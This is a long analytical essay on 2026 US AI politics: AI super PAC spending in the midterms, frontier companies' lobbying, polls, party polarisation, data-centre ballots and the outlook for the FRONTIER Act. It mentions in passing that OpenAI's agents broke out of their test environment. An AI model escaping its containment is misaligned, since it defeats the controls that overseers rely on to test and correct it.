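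By that standard, Bores's defeat might still have scared legislators off. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, argued that the fight had made AI safety more prominent and that he would welcome another. In an article reproduced by Encode, Kovacevich answered that people only need to spin when they fail. Kovacevich has the better case about the race, but Carson's argument is about how politicians behaved afterwards. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month after the primary, suggests that at least a few were not deterred.

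### Why the totals differ

Reports on the midterms give sums from about $50 million to $250 million for what sounds like the same thing.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs in federal filings up to November 6 |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries only |

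The largest figure comes from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), but about $170 million of it was crypto money, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a similar figure, $79 million, from White's tracker. Gage uses Transformer's tracker, and the remaining gap of about $7 million probably reflects timing and which groups each tracker includes. Sledge counted the $50.7 million.

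Sledge's total for the Bores race is $21.3 million because he counted only the two main networks. Rogelberg's $27 million also includes allied groups, such as one funded by Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the payments company Ripple.

Outsiders cannot fully account for the money that Leading the Future has raised. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reports that the network had raised more than $140 million. In July its three super PACs had disclosed only $75.8 million, according to Citation Needed, the newsletter that runs White's tracker. The difference may partly be later gifts, unpaid pledges and money held by an affiliated nonprofit. The Brockmans, for example, had pledged $50 million and paid half. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's article, adds that the network sent more than $30 million through new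 companies in Delaware, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

Estimates of how much of the money went to competitive races differ because they count different spending. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races. White's figure also covers primaries, such as the one in Manhattan, and crypto super PACs, which spent $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio. The well-publicised defeat of "crypto and AI" was mainly crypto's.

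### A perfect record in a Democratic year

A super PAC can produce an impressive win rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. The crypto network Fairshake claimed success in 86 of its 93 races, but White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future did something similar in the early primaries. Its Republican arm spent $747,550 on one Texas candidate and $511,025 on another, and neither race was close, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

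In November the network spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and lost the three competitive races it chose. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where the Republican it supported, Darline Graham, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Stan reports that the network spent $4.8 million on Graham, but Gage reports that federal filings showed $3.2 million by November 6, so the sum is uncertain. Three races are too few to show that the industry's support harmed a candidate.

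Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together could claim that all eleven of their targets lost, though these were ten people because both groups had targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. If each of nine vulnerable Republicans had an 80 percent chance of losing with no AI money involved, and the chances were independent, all nine would lose about 13 percent of the time (0.8⁹). At 90 percent each, that rises to 39 percent. A national wave moves races together, which makes all nine losing even more likely.

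Public First's results suggest that a candidate's party mattered more than their position on AI. It supported both Republicans and Democrats who favoured safeguards. All four Democrats on Gage's list won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will represent San Francisco in Congress. Of the five Republicans, all but Pete Ricketts of Nebraska lost. If positions on AI had decided these races, the Republicans should have done about as well as the Democrats.

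The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, is more informative. Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Leading the Future had backed, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. A national swing to the Democrats can't explain why one candidate on the left beat another. But Curi puts Guardrails Alliance's total budget for that race and two others at $1.2 million, and Gomez may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare the targeted candidates with similar untargeted ones, or randomly vary the advertising between areas.

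The elections therefore show that the industry's spending did not win it a friendly Congress, but they provide little evidence about whether spending by AI safety supporters leads to regulation. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says it will return in 2028. Its threat to legislators is weaker than it was in early 2026, before it had lost any races.

### Anthropic's motives

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Researchers more often apply the term to companies that weaken regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), for example, maps industry interference with AI rules. Sacks instead meant that Anthropic wanted strict rules because they would hurt its competitors,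 much like the bootleggers who supported Sunday closing laws.

Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a testing law costs $10 million a year for a developer that already tests its models and $60 million for one that does not. If the second developer has to raise its prices and the first gains $15 million a year in profit from customers who switch, the first is $5 million better off after paying for the testing.

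Anthropic's requests partly fit this theory. In its July 2026 statement, the company asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for action against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Both measures would hurt Chinese competitors, whose cheap open models take customers from American companies. A duty to withdraw a dangerous model would also be easier to meet for Anthropic, which keeps control of its models, than for a company that lets anyone download them.

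Sacks applied the theory to start-ups, where it fits less well. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and the strictest check in the FRONTIER Act applies above $5 billion. These laws burden Anthropic but spare nearly all its smaller rivals. Anthropic also asked for independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for government to "slow or block" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A regulator with that power in 2026 might well have used it on Anthropic first, since Anthropic's Mythos model was the one that alarmed officials.

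A more serious reason for doubt is the gap between what Anthropic says it wants and what it drafts. In July it said that transparency alone was no longer enough, but critics considered its leaked bill weak. Anthropic may have judged that nothing stronger could pass, but a company that wanted credit for supporting regulation without its burdens would have acted in much the same way.

The political division is real, whatever the motive. Kovacevich believes that Leading the Future would not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state safety laws, and the two sides' supporters have spent tens of millions of dollars opposing each other. DuPont's mixed motives did not make the Montreal Protocol less binding. For a legislator, Anthropic's motives matter less than which clauses it would defend in a final negotiation, and nobody has yet seen it defend any in a final negotiation over a law that could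 block a release.

### OpenAI changes sides, in part

By autumn 2026 the split between the companies had changed. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that Brockman stopped donating to Leading the Future after paying $25 million. He had told colleagues in June that he felt terrible about the distraction it was causing. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes this to pressure from staff, some of whom had donated to a rival super PAC. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, so their employees have a kind of influence that outside campaigns lack.

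OpenAI's policy changed as well. In September, its head of policy said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and was backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits. Its agents had broken out of their test environment two months earlier. OpenAI may have been responding to that evidence, as DuPont did in 1988, or trying to shape a law it now considered likely.

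If three of the leading developers support audits, opponents can no longer argue that the industry cannot accept mandatory testing. But investors and the makers of open models can still object, and neither audit bill had passed by early December. The companies agree more on preemption than on safety. A bill that combined audits with a ban on stricter state laws could win the support of developers who spent 2026 on opposite sides, and safety groups would then face a united industry asking for a weaker law than those groups want.

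## Does public attention help, or does it split the parties?

If frontier developers unite behind a weak federal law, safety groups will need voters to push for a stronger one. Most Americans already want AI regulated, but that gives a senator little reason to defy the industry, because a voter can favour mandatory testing yet care far more about petrol prices and never mention AI to a politician. Public attention may have different effects on whether voters support a rule, whether they rank it above other issues and whether they act on it. It may also push the two parties to opposite sides, which would make it much harder to get 60 votes in the Senate.

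### From under 1 percent to 56 percent

Polls easily find agreement on regulating AI. The poll for the Pro-Human AI Declaration found majorities for strong oversight and even for prohibiting superintelligence. But how highly people rank AI as an issue depends heavily on the question they are asked.

*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites two October polls in which almost nobody called AI the most important issue, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites a third. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, got a similar result after the midterms (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in the exit poll that Gage cites, the figure was 56 percent.

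| Poll, 2026 | What it asked | AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Exit poll, November | Whether it was a crucial or major factor in your vote | 56% |

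These results are compatible. Suppose 100 voters all care most about the cost of living, and 56 of them also consider AI a major factor. A poll that asks for one top issue will put AI at zero, while a poll that asks about each issue separately will put it at 56 percent. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that the exit poll found larger shares for corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than for AI. According to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), a survey of voters in all 50 states suggests that exasperation with President Trump explains much of the election result.

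A small group of voters can still matter if it votes on one issue. Hashim and colleagues note that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, yet people who vote on them alone can swing elections. If 3 percent of voters chose a candidate because of AI and split two to one, the favoured candidate would gain a net 1 percentage point, which would decide only a very close race.

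The share of Americans who named AI as a policy priority also more than doubled from December to September, when it reached 16 percent, Boudreau (2026) reports in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* for the pollster Navigator Research. That was still far below the shares for jobs and the cost of living.

### An experiment on getting people to act

Battiston and colleagues tested whether political arguments about AI lead people to act. Their preregistered survey experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, used competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The outcomes included people's beliefs about those effects, the policies they wanted, and whether they signed petitions on Change.org, which is a small act but better evidence than a promise to act.

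Respondents knew little about AI, were widely pessimistic about jobs and wanted governments to intervene. The narratives moved their policy preferences in the expected directions. But people who encountered them became less engaged in political action, and support for the most extreme petitions fell.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build a movement by making AI a partisan issue, and Battiston and colleagues think it helps explain why politicians have hesitated to raise the subject. The fall in support for extreme petitions is more encouraging for a bipartisan bill, since it left people less polarised. The researchers suggest that a technology with such uncertain effects may not divide voters the way earlier economic shocks did.

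The experiment is less informative about safety law because its narratives concerned the economy, and a warning about catastrophe might affect people differently. A narrative in a survey also influences people much less than months of advertising and conversation with neighbours. The paper appeared in March 2026, before the OpenAI breakout and most of the midterm campaign.

### Whether Congress follows the public

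Public attention can matter even if few people act, because politicians may notice what people are talking about. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI with 1,477 by members of Congress, all posted from 2017 to 2019. It identified messages about innovation and economic growth, about ethics and social harm, and about competition with other countries.

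The statistical test asks whether the public's earlier messages help predict what Congress discusses next. In simplified form:

Congress's attention now = a + b × Congress's earlier attention + c × the public's earlier attention

If c is reliably above zero, public attention leads congressional attention. The second term matters because members of Congress who discussed AI last month will probably discuss it this month too, whatever the public does.

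The public led Congress's attention to AI in general. When Schiff looked at each subject separately, the public led only on economics and had no special influence on ethics, the category that would have included most safety concerns at the time. This may be because Congress needed less prompting on ethics, which came up in 28 percent of its messages about AI but only 5 percent of the public's.

Schiff cautions that this method is better at establishing timing than cause. The data also predate ChatGPT, and a tweet commits a politician to very little. Still, an earlier study of 100 policy topics found that Congress's priorities do not follow the general public's, so AI may be unusually open to public influence. His results suggest that campaigners can get Congress to talk about AI more easily than they can choose which AI issues it discusses.

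### Four triggers of party conflict

Early American AI policy was often bipartisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines why, using a survey of state legislators and four case studies of laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. It identifies four choices that can set off party conflict over a new issue. Most of the examples in the table come from the paper.

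| Trigger | Less likely to divide the parties | More likely to divide them |
|---|---|---|
| How people define the problem | AI as a new problem | AI as a cause of racial bias in policing |
| Which policy tool they propose | Limited product safety rules | A basic income funded by a tax on robots |
| Who takes part | Academics whom both parties trust | Civil rights groups or technology executives |
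| Which policy area the issue joins | Planning for natural disasters | Criminal justice or consumer protection |

Sponsors of early bills could avoid these triggers because neither party owned the issue. One method they used is what Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". The sponsor looks for a friendlier policy area, rather than a friendlier committee or court as in venue shopping. She might present a bill on insurers' algorithms as a matter of fair pricing to keep it out of the argument about race.

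Both the survey and the case studies showed broad bipartisan support, even for some types of regulation that might have been controversial. But this evidence probably overstates how much the parties agree. The survey went to 7,355 legislators by email, and only 129 offices, about 2 percent, replied. Those offices may have been the ones most interested in AI. The case studies covered only bills that had passed, where legislators had already found a compromise.

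Agreement between the parties later weakened as AI became tied to issues on which they already disagreed, lobbyists coordinated better, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. The last change is a problem for safety campaigners because strong regulation is itself likely to divide the parties. A bill that moves from requiring published plans to requiring government approval raises old arguments about the size of government, even if its sponsors avoid publicity.

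Jacobson and colleagues expect that when the public can easily see and understand a policy area, parties are more likely to fight over it, but industry or technical insiders will find it harder to capture. Leicht worries about the party conflict, while Culpepper's research on quiet politics gives a reason to want the protection from capture.

### When climate policy divided the parties

Climate change shows how an issue can go from bipartisan to partisan. In June 1988, during a heat wave, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". In 1992 he signed the United Nations climate treaty, which set no binding limits on emissions, and the Senate readily approved it.

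Binding limits on emissions were harder to agree on. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries from new commitments or would seriously harm the US economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. In 2003 the Senate voted 55 to 43 against a bill by the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman to cap emissions, with only six Republicans in favour. The House passed a broader cap in 2009 by 219 to 212 with eight Republican votes, but the Senate never voted on it.

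Voters also split by party over the same period. In 1997, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with roughly four in ten Republicans.

Public attention to climate change in 1988 didn't immediately split the parties. The issue remained public but not especially partisan for almost a decade, and the parties split when the debate moved from acknowledging the problem to imposing costly limits. Fossil fuel companies and conservative groups campaigned against the limits, and many Republican voters probably followed politicians and commentators they trusted.

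Costly requirements don't always divide the parties, though. In 1990, large majorities of both parties voted to cap the pollution that causes acid rain. A Republican president had proposed that law, and the damage to lakes and forests was easier to see.

The climate case also shows the risk of passing a law with one party's votes. Congress enacted large clean energy subsidies in 2022 with no Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut many of them back. The subsidies reached the third stage of the scale by becoming law, but did badly at the fourth.

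The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, like the 95 to 0 vote of 1997, showed what senators of both parties rejected but did not commit them to a binding rule. Still, the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties and would allow halt orders, so at least some Republicans have already accepted a strong tool for regulating AI.

### A gap on data centres and little else

Newsweek used votes and public statements to rate every sitting member of Congress on AI from 1 (a sceptic) to 5 (a "booster"). The two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and the economy, and national security, but far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (*Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026).

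So the parties differed most on the AI issue that got the most attention in the campaign. This fits the idea that attention divides them, but the causation could run the other way, since Democrats had more reason to campaign on an issue where they already differed from Republicans. Averages can also hide disagreement within a party, since a party whose members all score 3 has the same average as one split evenly between 1s and 5s. And many members have never had to vote on frontier safety, so the parties might move apart when they do.

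Voters were less divided than their representatives. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit polls opposed a new data centre in their area, although they mostly voted for Republican candidates. In *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum*, Parks (2026) reported in July that opposition had risen among supporters of both parties since January and was highest among Democrats.

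Politicians divided over climate change and their voters followed, but Republican politicians may be following their voters on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, grew more sceptical of data centres before losing his seat, and a super PAC that Trump backs attacked Democrats for their links to the industry.

It is unclear whether Republicans lost seats over the issue. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters, but this is evidence that the issue hurt them only if boosters were clearly rarer among Republicans who won. A poll publicised by the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). However, Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres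 in their advertisements tended to do worse than other Democrats. Reason suggests this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats less to attack. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run such advertisements.

### Why the ballot counts differ

People acted on the issue most clearly on November 3, when local ballots let voters restrict data centres directly. Reports give several totals for these votes.

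| Result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 40 of 41 | Ballotpedia's list: 27 limits approved and 13 pro-development measures defeated |
| 46 of 47 | Alex Lundry's list, also for November 3 only |
| All but two of 41 | A report from the day after the vote |
| More than 30 | Only the restrictions that passed |

All 47 measures in *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) were on the ballot on November 3, so the six local votes held earlier in 2026 do not explain why this total is six higher than the other main total, 41. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online guide to American elections, lists those six votes separately.

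The lists differ mainly in which measures they include. Lundry lists seven moratoriums in Maine and Bonatesta lists three, which could explain four of the six extra measures. The total of more than 30 leaves out the pro-development measures that voters rejected. Lundry counts 13 of those and one restriction that failed, which leaves 33 restrictions that passed. The day-after count of two exceptions was presumably premature.

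Both lists have the same exception, Harwood in North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Elsewhere the results were seldom close. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents gathered signatures to challenge four rezonings by their city council, and about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn them. Across all 47 measures, 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes favoured restriction. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions voted in similar ways.

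These places were not a random sample of the country. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and many were on the ballot because residents were already angry. A local ballot also avoids most of the veto points that stop a bill in Congress.

### From data centres to frontier models

In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) argues that the midterms gave Democrats a mandate to rein in frontier labs as well as data centres. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) agrees that strong laws on frontier AI became much more likely, though he doesn't think AI decided most people's votes.

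Some evidence suggests that anger at data centres extends to the companies that use them. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm, described focus groups in which people called data centres "soulless" and apparently feared they would be used for surveillance. Few changed their minds when told that data centres also support Netflix and satellite navigation. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry about losing control of a fast-changing world rather than about any one thing AI was doing. People who feel that way might well support a power to halt a model.

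There is more specific evidence against a carry-over from opposing data centres to opposing AI development. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), only 29 percent of Trump's MAGA supporters would back a data centre within 10 miles of their home. Yet 55 percent of the same group wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. Many of them evidently object more to a nearby data centre than to AI development. This doesn't mean they oppose testing, since a company can submit a model for testing without pausing development.

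Companies may also be able to satisfy opponents of data centres by paying for power lines, without submitting any models for testing. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that support for statewide moratoriums softens if AI companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. Before the election, Republicans in Congress tried a similar approach with a bill to keep the cost of grid upgrades off household bills, but it failed. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability and that data centres were the part of that issue voters could see.

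Safety campaigners who use this anger therefore take on two risks. Congress could satisfy the public with a law on electricity prices, much as governors could satisfy performers with likeness laws. And if campaigners put data centres and model testing in one bill, the party divide over data centres could spread to model testing, where the parties are still close. Data centres could also divide Democrats. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect that pressure to deliver results on AI will fracture the party, which won with very different kinds of candidate.

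Public anger about AI has probably made politicians less afraid of the industry, which helps every AI bill a little. But it gives them little reason to choose a bill on testing AI models over an easier and more popular one on electricity. Safety groups could ask for separate votes on the two issues. They could then use public distrust of AI companies to get a hearing for rules on frontier models, and leave decisions about data center construction to towns and states.

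## What the four views predict for the US Congress of 2027

Even a separate vote on frontier models would need support from both parties. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have large Democratic majorities, but Democrats alone can't end debate in the Senate or override a veto. Its first year will test the four views, whose predictions differ on when a federal law passes, how strong it is and what it does to state law.

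### Four senators or eleven

By December 4, Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Two of the undecided seats are in Louisiana, where runoffs take place on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). In the Senate, a late win in Alaska brought the Democrats to 56 seats (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). That total includes two senators who only caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

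| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of all Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 | 0% |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 | 17% |

These figures assume that every member votes and every Democrat votes for the bill. If Democrats win both runoffs, they will need 28 House Republicans to override a veto.

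House Democrats can lose 42 of their own members and still pass a bill without any Republicans. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups within a party have a lot of influence when its majority is narrow, so a majority this large should weaken them. But in the Senate, every Democrat who votes no has to be replaced by another Republican.

Preemption could easily cause such losses. Suppose the Senate has 56 Democrats, and a testing bill that overrides state laws attracts eight Republicans but loses five Democrats. It gets 59 votes, one short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Without preemption, the bill keeps all 56 Democrats but attracts only three Republicans, so it still gets 59.

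The bill needs four Republican senators if President Trump signs it and eleven if he vetoes it. In his first term Congress overrode one of his ten vetoes, on the annual defence bill, which became law in January 2021. A testing duty inside a defence bill would therefore be harder for him to veto than one in a separate bill. House leaders tried to use the defence bill for preemption in 2025. From January, Democrats will decide what the House version contains.

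### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. LegiScan lists three from each party. The duties in the July text increase with the size of the developer:

| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model at release, and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
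| Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan that meets federal minimum requirements, and pay for a yearly audit of compliance |
| Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess whether the safeguards are adequate, with reports at least every six months |

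The bill's verifier would do more than the auditor under Illinois's law, who only checks whether a company follows its own plan. But the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with more risk than a less useful one. The full text, which Trahan's office published, also sets penalties for developers that deny the verifier access or fail to respond to a report, but none for developers that reject the recommended changes. Unless later regulations fill that gap, a verifier who finds a serious weakness could expose it but couldn't make the developer fix it unless a catastrophe were imminent.

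Two other clauses would limit the government. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing. The emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would create a power to halt models, but it might rule out a repeat of June's export controls.

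The July bill preempts state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, but its preemption has no end date, while the draft's would have lasted three years. States could not impose new duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports, or require approval before release because of catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't require such approval either. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws. It is less clear whether a state could order a shutdown, as California's government has recommended, because shutdowns may not be among the subjects the bill preempts.

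In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards and said advice from researchers and civil society groups had improved the June draft. Preemption would come before enforcement, though. If the July text became law on March 1, 2027, preemption would presumably start that day, because the clause sets no later date, while safety plans and audits would be due by March 2028. If the government licensed its first verifier in January 2028, the largest developers would have until January 2029, the month the next president takes office, to hire one.

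### Stronger bills and the White House Accord

Trahan no longer considers her own bill enough. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) calls requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act "table stakes" and says they once seemed the most a Republican Congress would accept. Her planned update would place independent evaluators inside the largest developers and require reports of near misses. It would also let the government order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. That would close the gap in the verifier's powers. As she describes it, officials could act before a catastrophe was imminent.

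The White House prefers the accord it announced in September. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began the discussions and circulated language that ended up in it, according to a Semafor report cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The accord relies on safeguards run by the companies, outside audits and oversight by company boards. It leaves room for later legislation but sets up no regulator. Reuters reported that the six participating companies must hire auditors and, by December 31, form internal safety teams, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

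Those dates fall just before and just after the new Congress meets. If the companies miss them, supporters of a law will have fresh evidence that voluntary promises fail. If the companies meet them, opponents can say that a law is unnecessary, but supporters can reply that companies already paying for audits would lose little if audits became compulsory. Some Republicans may find that reply attractive. *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) urges the party to write Trump's accord into law to win the issue by 2028. Sean Spicer was Trump's first White House press secretary, so a Republican senator could support binding audits by this route without breaking with the president.

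| Measure | Place on the ladder | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | First rung, though its audits resemble the fourth | Companies are carrying it out |
| The accord written into law | Up to the fourth | An idea in a newspaper article |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Second to fourth, and the sixth in emergencies | In committee, with a month left |
| Trahan's update | The same rungs, with a wider power to pause models | Planned |
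| Senate draft on unsafe models | Just below the fifth | Unpublished when Reuters reported it |
| Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill | Sixth | Introduced in July |

### Optimists and sceptics

The day after the election, Hashim wrote in Transformer that strong AI legislation looked "much more likely". The main reason to agree is that Democrats will chair every committee and choose what reaches the floor, so Ted Cruz will no longer be able to cancel a session of the Senate Commerce Committee. That removes several early veto points but leaves the two hardest, the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster and the president's veto.

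Under a demanding version of the optimistic forecast, a law stronger than the July FRONTIER Act passes by the end of June 2027. Congress would have less than six months to write a new text, take it through committees in both chambers, hold two floor votes and get the president's signature. Congress passed the 1962 drug law less than three months after the thalidomide news, but Kefauver had already spent years on hearings and drafts. To meet the June deadline, Trahan's update would have to be further along at the start of 2027 than it now appears to be.

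Sceptics can point first to divisions among Democrats. In September, Janssen's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027* (2026) described a party with several competing AI proposals when it needed one plan. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, although two other Democrats supported it alongside Trahan. Franzen also sees no single Democratic mandate on AI in the election results.

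The president is a bigger obstacle. In June Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies. In November an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), still described Trump as opposed to regulating AI, but said some Republicans, notably Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had distanced themselves from his position. A growing number of Democratic leaders think the contrast with Trump helps them. If Democrats expect to campaign on that contrast in 2028, they may prefer a strong bill that he vetoes to a moderate one that he signs.

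Congress's record on social media is also discouraging. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms take reasonable care to protect children. Despite popular concern and sympathetic victims, the House never voted on it before that Congress ended. The comparison is a little too gloomy for 2027, because different parties controlled the two chambers in 2024. Congress also passed a narrow law in 2025, the Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove sexual images published without the subject's consent. If AI follows that pattern, a single well-defined duty has better prospects than a comprehensive law.

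A law could also pass and have little effect. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and in 2025 Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. The FRONTIER Act would give his Commerce Secretary the power to halt models, but the Secretary could choose never to use it. State attorneys general could sue over missing plans, audits and assessments, but not to enforce a halt order.

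### One forecast from each view

The forecasts below are inferences from the four views, and their proponents might derive different ones.

| View | Timing | Strength | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shifts of attention | Within about a year of a severe incident, and otherwise no major law | Fifth or sixth rung | Narrow or none |
| Lasting coalitions of belief | No strong law before January 2029 | Second and third rungs until then | Only in return for standards set by government |
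| Cross-interest alliances | Late 2027, in a package with other AI issues | Fourth rung | Narrow, with many exceptions |
| Early settlement between experts and companies | By autumn 2027, before the presidential primaries take over | Fourth rung, with halt orders for emergencies | Broad for frontier models |

If sudden attention is decisive, the election matters less than the next incident. Friction has held back federal rules since ChatGPT appeared, so the eventual change should be large, and few senators would want to cancel state safety laws while voters were frightened. It would count against this view if an AI system killed many people early in 2027, investigators quickly traced the deaths to a frontier model, and neither chamber had voted on a safety bill by the end of the year. Several bills are ready, so a lack of proposals could not explain the failure. A strong law passed in a quiet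 year would be weaker evidence against the view, because its defenders could say that the incidents of 2026 had already caused the shift.

The advocacy coalition framework predicts slower change because opponents of binding rules will still hold the presidency. If its hypothesis about coalitions in power is right, Congress might add reporting duties to the present system of voluntary commitments, but it probably could not replace company judgement with government standards. If Trump signed a law that did so, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The framework's later, looser version could explain even such a law, since an election is an external shock, which is a good reason to test the stricter version.

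Who supports the final text will test the view that strong regulation depends on cross-interest alliances. Unions, parents' groups and safety organisations agree most easily on defending state law, so this view predicts that they will keep preemption narrow and that each will want something in the bill for its own members. Negotiating such a package would take most of the year. A strong law backed only by safety groups and frontier developers, with unions and parents' groups absent or opposed, would show that a broad alliance was unnecessary. It would be weaker evidence against the view if parents' groups accepted rules on chatbots in exchange for an end to state audits of frontier models.

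The fourth view favours something close to the July FRONTIER Act, with precise duties for a few large developers in return for one national standard. Leicht has moved away from expecting a quiet bargain, but his argument still implies that a deal gets harder as the presidential campaign approaches. The claim that good safety rules need an early settlement with the companies would be hard to defend if Congress instead passed Trahan's stronger update late in 2027, after a loud public campaign and without the preemption clause, and technical experts considered it workable.

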